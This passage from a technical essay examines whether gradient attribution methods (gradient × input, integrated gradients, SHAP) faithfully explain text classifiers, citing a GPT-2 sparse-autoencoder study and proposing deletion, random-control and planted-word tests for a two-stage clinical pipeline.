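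Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness with both models, but it beat random scores by 0.14 with one and only 0.02 with the other. No method was clearly best on sufficiency. Plain gradients and gradient × input never differed by more than 0.004 in these averages, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either. Integrated gradients used 16 steps, slightly fewer than the 20 to 300 that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends, which may have hurt their results.

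These results agree with Achtibat and colleagues' finding that gradient × input was barely better than a random order on another large language model. Neither finding transfers directly to a single-layer encoder, whose gradients are much smoother. Huang and Chan's correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the texts more natural because, as they acknowledge, zeroed embeddings are also unfamiliar inputs.

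### Predicting the size and direction of an effect

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested gradient methods on features inside a language model instead of on words. They extracted the features from the small language model GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a much longer one, here with 32,768 features. Most of the features are zero for any given input, and many of the rest correspond to something people can recognise. They then trained two sentiment classifiers on the features, one linear and one with a hidden layer. The classifiers' input resembles a bag of words, with features in place of words.

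The study scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, measured from an average baseline, and averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences. It then raised each of 116 features in turn inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these shifts. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

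| Classifier | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Classifier's weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Hidden layer | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Hidden layer | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Hidden layer | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The three methods are mathematically identical for the linear classifier, so they share a row. They weakly predicted the size of an effect but did not predict its direction. The classifier's weights, which are its plain gradient, did predict direction. This fits the difference between sensitivity and contribution, since sensitivity describes how the output responds to changes such as raising a feature.

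The failure on direction has a simpler cause as well. For the linear classifier, the averaged score of feature $j$ is

$$w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average over the 2,000 sentences and $\mu_j$ is its average over the 100 training sentences that form the baseline. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between the averages is mostly sampling error. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average of 0.31 in the large sample. If its average in the baseline sample is 0.33, its score is −0.04. Another 100 sentences might have an average of 0.29, and the score would be +0.04. The sign is therefore close to a coin toss, and the result says little about gradient × input in a single document.

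Xie and Al-Moubayed ran tests on single sentences that support this explanation. They set features to zero instead of raising them, and looked only at features active in the sentence. With the linear classifier, the correlation with direction was −0.311 for the averaged scores and 0.144 for scores from the sentence itself, which is better but still low.

The correlations may be low partly because the scores explain the classifier while the experiment measures GPT-2. The linear classifier's weights predict changes in its own logit exactly, so a correlation of 0.410 with GPT-2's behaviour partly reflects how differently the two models use the features. The evidence is also fragile, because none of the individual tests remained significant after correction when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis on ten random selections of 20 features. However, samples this small could easily miss a real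 effect.

Two of their other findings also apply to word rankings. With the hidden-layer classifier, the feature rankings from integrated gradients and gradient × input correlated at 0.80, yet neither method predicted direction. Agreement between two gradient methods is therefore poor evidence that either is faithful. They also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change, and contribution scores were again much worse at detecting what was missing than what was present. When they added a clause such as "it was awful" to a neutral sentence, the scores separated the features that had changed from others with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.520, close to chance.

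### Is a local score faithful?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that gradients fail before any such test begins. It defines an explanation as faithful if it meets two conditions for a stated set of changes to the input. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict the effect of each change to within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta_{\text{observed}} - \Delta_{\text{predicted}}| \le \xi.$$

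The second, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the changed inputs. According to the paper, people want to know what happens when a word is removed, and a gradient can predict that only if the model is nearly linear all the way from the original input to the one without the word. Ordinary training does nothing to make the model linear in this way. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which is presenting a language model it trained to meet these conditions, so the company has an interest in a definition that ordinary models fail.

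The argument is correct for document A. The gradient's estimate of the effect of removing "pressor" was off by 0.512, so the score would count as unfaithful under any smaller tolerance.

But the definition depends on which changes we choose. If we only raise the value of "ventilator" by 0.01, the prediction is off by about 0.00001, and the same gradient passes easily. DeYoung and colleagues similarly say that gradients have a clear meaning, namely how small changes to the input affect the output. A gradient that correctly measures the effect of small changes isn't unfaithful just because someone reads it as measuring something else.

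Which side is right depends on the length of the text. In a three-word document, any edit is a large change, so the local question has little practical use. In a long note with a length-normalised TF-IDF vector, one more mention of a word might change its value by only 0.05. That change in "ventilator" would move the logit of document A by 0.0404, and the gradient predicts 0.0407. Removing every mention of a word from the note is still a large change, so the objection applies again.

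*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds that a user may not be able to tell how linear a model is. This worry is exaggerated when we can delete the word and rerun the pipeline.

### A protocol for the two-stage pipeline

Four checks would help show whether word lists like those in the clinical study are faithful. All of them should use documents not used in training.

A deletion test removes words from the encoder's input, because removing coordinates of the dense representation would test only the classifier. For each document, the test sets the entries of the highest-ranked 1, 5, 10 and 20 words to zero, redoes any length normalisation, and reruns the encoder and classifier. It records the signed change in the logit, or in the difference between two logits. To test a significance score, it deletes the same list of words from every document and averages the absolute changes.

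Deletion can't test words that a document doesn't contain. An evaluator can test these by adding one occurrence and comparing the measured change with the predicted one. Present and absent words need separate results, because a ranking may work for one group and fail for the other.

The next step is to repeat the deletions with random words from the same document, using at least 100 random sets for each number of words. Each random word is matched to a ranked one by its count and by how many documents contain it. Otherwise, deleting "the" removes far more text than deleting "brbpr", and the comparison has the same kind of bias that Huang and Chan found. A harder control uses the words with the largest encoder weights. If the ranking doesn't beat that list, it may reflect the encoder more than the classifier. For the 3,081 test patients, 100 random sets at each of four sizes require about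 0.4 trillion multiplications, which should take a modern graphics processor less than a minute.

The third check uses a planted word that is unrelated to the outcome. The encoder must already represent the word, because a made-up one would have no trained weights. The tester adds it to some of the training documents of one class, retrains only the classifier, and then inserts the word into test documents to confirm that the prediction changes. If it does, the word should rank near the top, perhaps alongside words with similar encoder weights. The tester also measures the effects of those similar words, since the model may really respond to them. A single planted word is too easy a test, so the tester repeats the check with two interchangeable ones.

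Finally, one can train a linear classifier directly on the bag of words and run the same tests on it. If the input isn't length-normalised, deleting a word must change this classifier's logit by exactly the word's weight times its input value, so any mismatch reveals a programming error. Comparing the linear classifier with the pipeline also tests the ranking method. If deleting "morgue" has a large effect on the linear classifier and almost none on the pipeline, a faithful method should rank the word high for the linear classifier and low for the pipeline. A method that ranks it high for both is probably responding to the text or the word's meaning rather than to how each model uses the word.
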